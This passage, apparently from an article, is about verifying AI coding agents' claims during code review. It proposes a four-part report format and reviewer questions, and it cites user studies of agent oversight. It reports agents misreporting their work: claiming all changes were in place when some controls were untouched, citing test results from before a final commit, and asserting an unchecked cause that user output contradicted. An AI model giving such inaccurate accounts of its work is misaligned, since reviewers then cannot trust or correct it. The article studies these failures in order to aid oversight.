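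This last risk mainly concerns companies that build the models, since a team that uses FaithDetector only during review doesn't train the agent. The missing records and FaithDetector's own mistakes matter more to the team. Both are good reasons to treat an alarm as a pointer to evidence and let a person decide whether to merge.

### Reports that are easier to check

A clearer report would help both people and software. In the date-parsing session, where the agent tested before its last edit, a report in the four-part format that Yang and colleagues propose might read:

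```text
Claim:         The parser reads 31/12/2026 correctly.
Revision:      Files as they were at 14:07, before the last commit
Conditions:    pytest -q, with no database
Record:        Session log, 14:07: 212 passed, 18 skipped
Not verified:  The last commit, the import page, dates such as 05/06/2026
```

This is longer than "Fixed; all 212 tests pass", but a reviewer can see without opening the log that someone needs to run the tests again. The harness could fill in the revision and the record automatically, leaving less for the model to get wrong. Only the model or a person can report what remains unverified, and either could leave something out. Signed test results also tie a result to a commit, but they don't list what nobody tested.

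The same format would help an agent that resumes the work later. Its notes should separate established results, with their evidence, from pending checks. A correction should identify the claim it replaces so that the old version doesn't remain elsewhere. Al Hasan and Biswas similarly recommend linking status reports to recorded commands, diffs and checks of the system's actual state.

For reviewers, Yang and colleagues turn their four categories of error into questions to ask before accepting the work. The table paraphrases them.

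| Type of claim | Question | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Success or completion | Which required results has the agent established, and under which conditions? | The original request, the conditions tested and any checks still to do |
| An observation | What does the record actually show? | The full output or list, including warnings |
| Evidence for a result | Does the evidence belong to this item and this revision? | The source file, the commit and the place where the change ended up |
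| A technical explanation | What supports the stated cause or rule? | The relevant code or output, and tests that separate one cause from another |

The question about success would have helped in a case where a user wanted a dropdown menu on a page. The agent updated one form, the program built without errors, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place". But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. A reviewer who compared the request with the whole page could have noticed this.

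One agent blamed a missing message on a tool's dry-run mode, in which the tool shows what it would do without changing anything. The agent claimed that the tool never prints the message in that mode, but the user then supplied dry-run output that contained it. The agent could have ruled out its explanation by doing one dry run before reporting.

The researchers advise making these checks a routine part of review, because reviewers who check only when they are suspicious will miss many errors. They also suggest matching the effort to the stakes of the decision. A miscounted list may do little harm, but a false claim that a security fix is in the deployed version could leave a service exposed.

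Nobody has tested whether the format or the questions lead reviewers to make better decisions. There are reasons to expect both benefits and difficulties. In a user study of agents that operate computers, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that showing the agent's process was important but had shortcomings. Users' criteria for correctness were subjective and changing, which made verification harder. Reviewers who distrust anything a model writes may ignore the extra fields unless they link to recorded output.

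The format also doesn't name a person who will own the code after the merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the survey of 239 practitioners, reports that respondents looked for such a person and for validation beyond CI. A team could add a name to the report, but only after that person has agreed to answer for the change.
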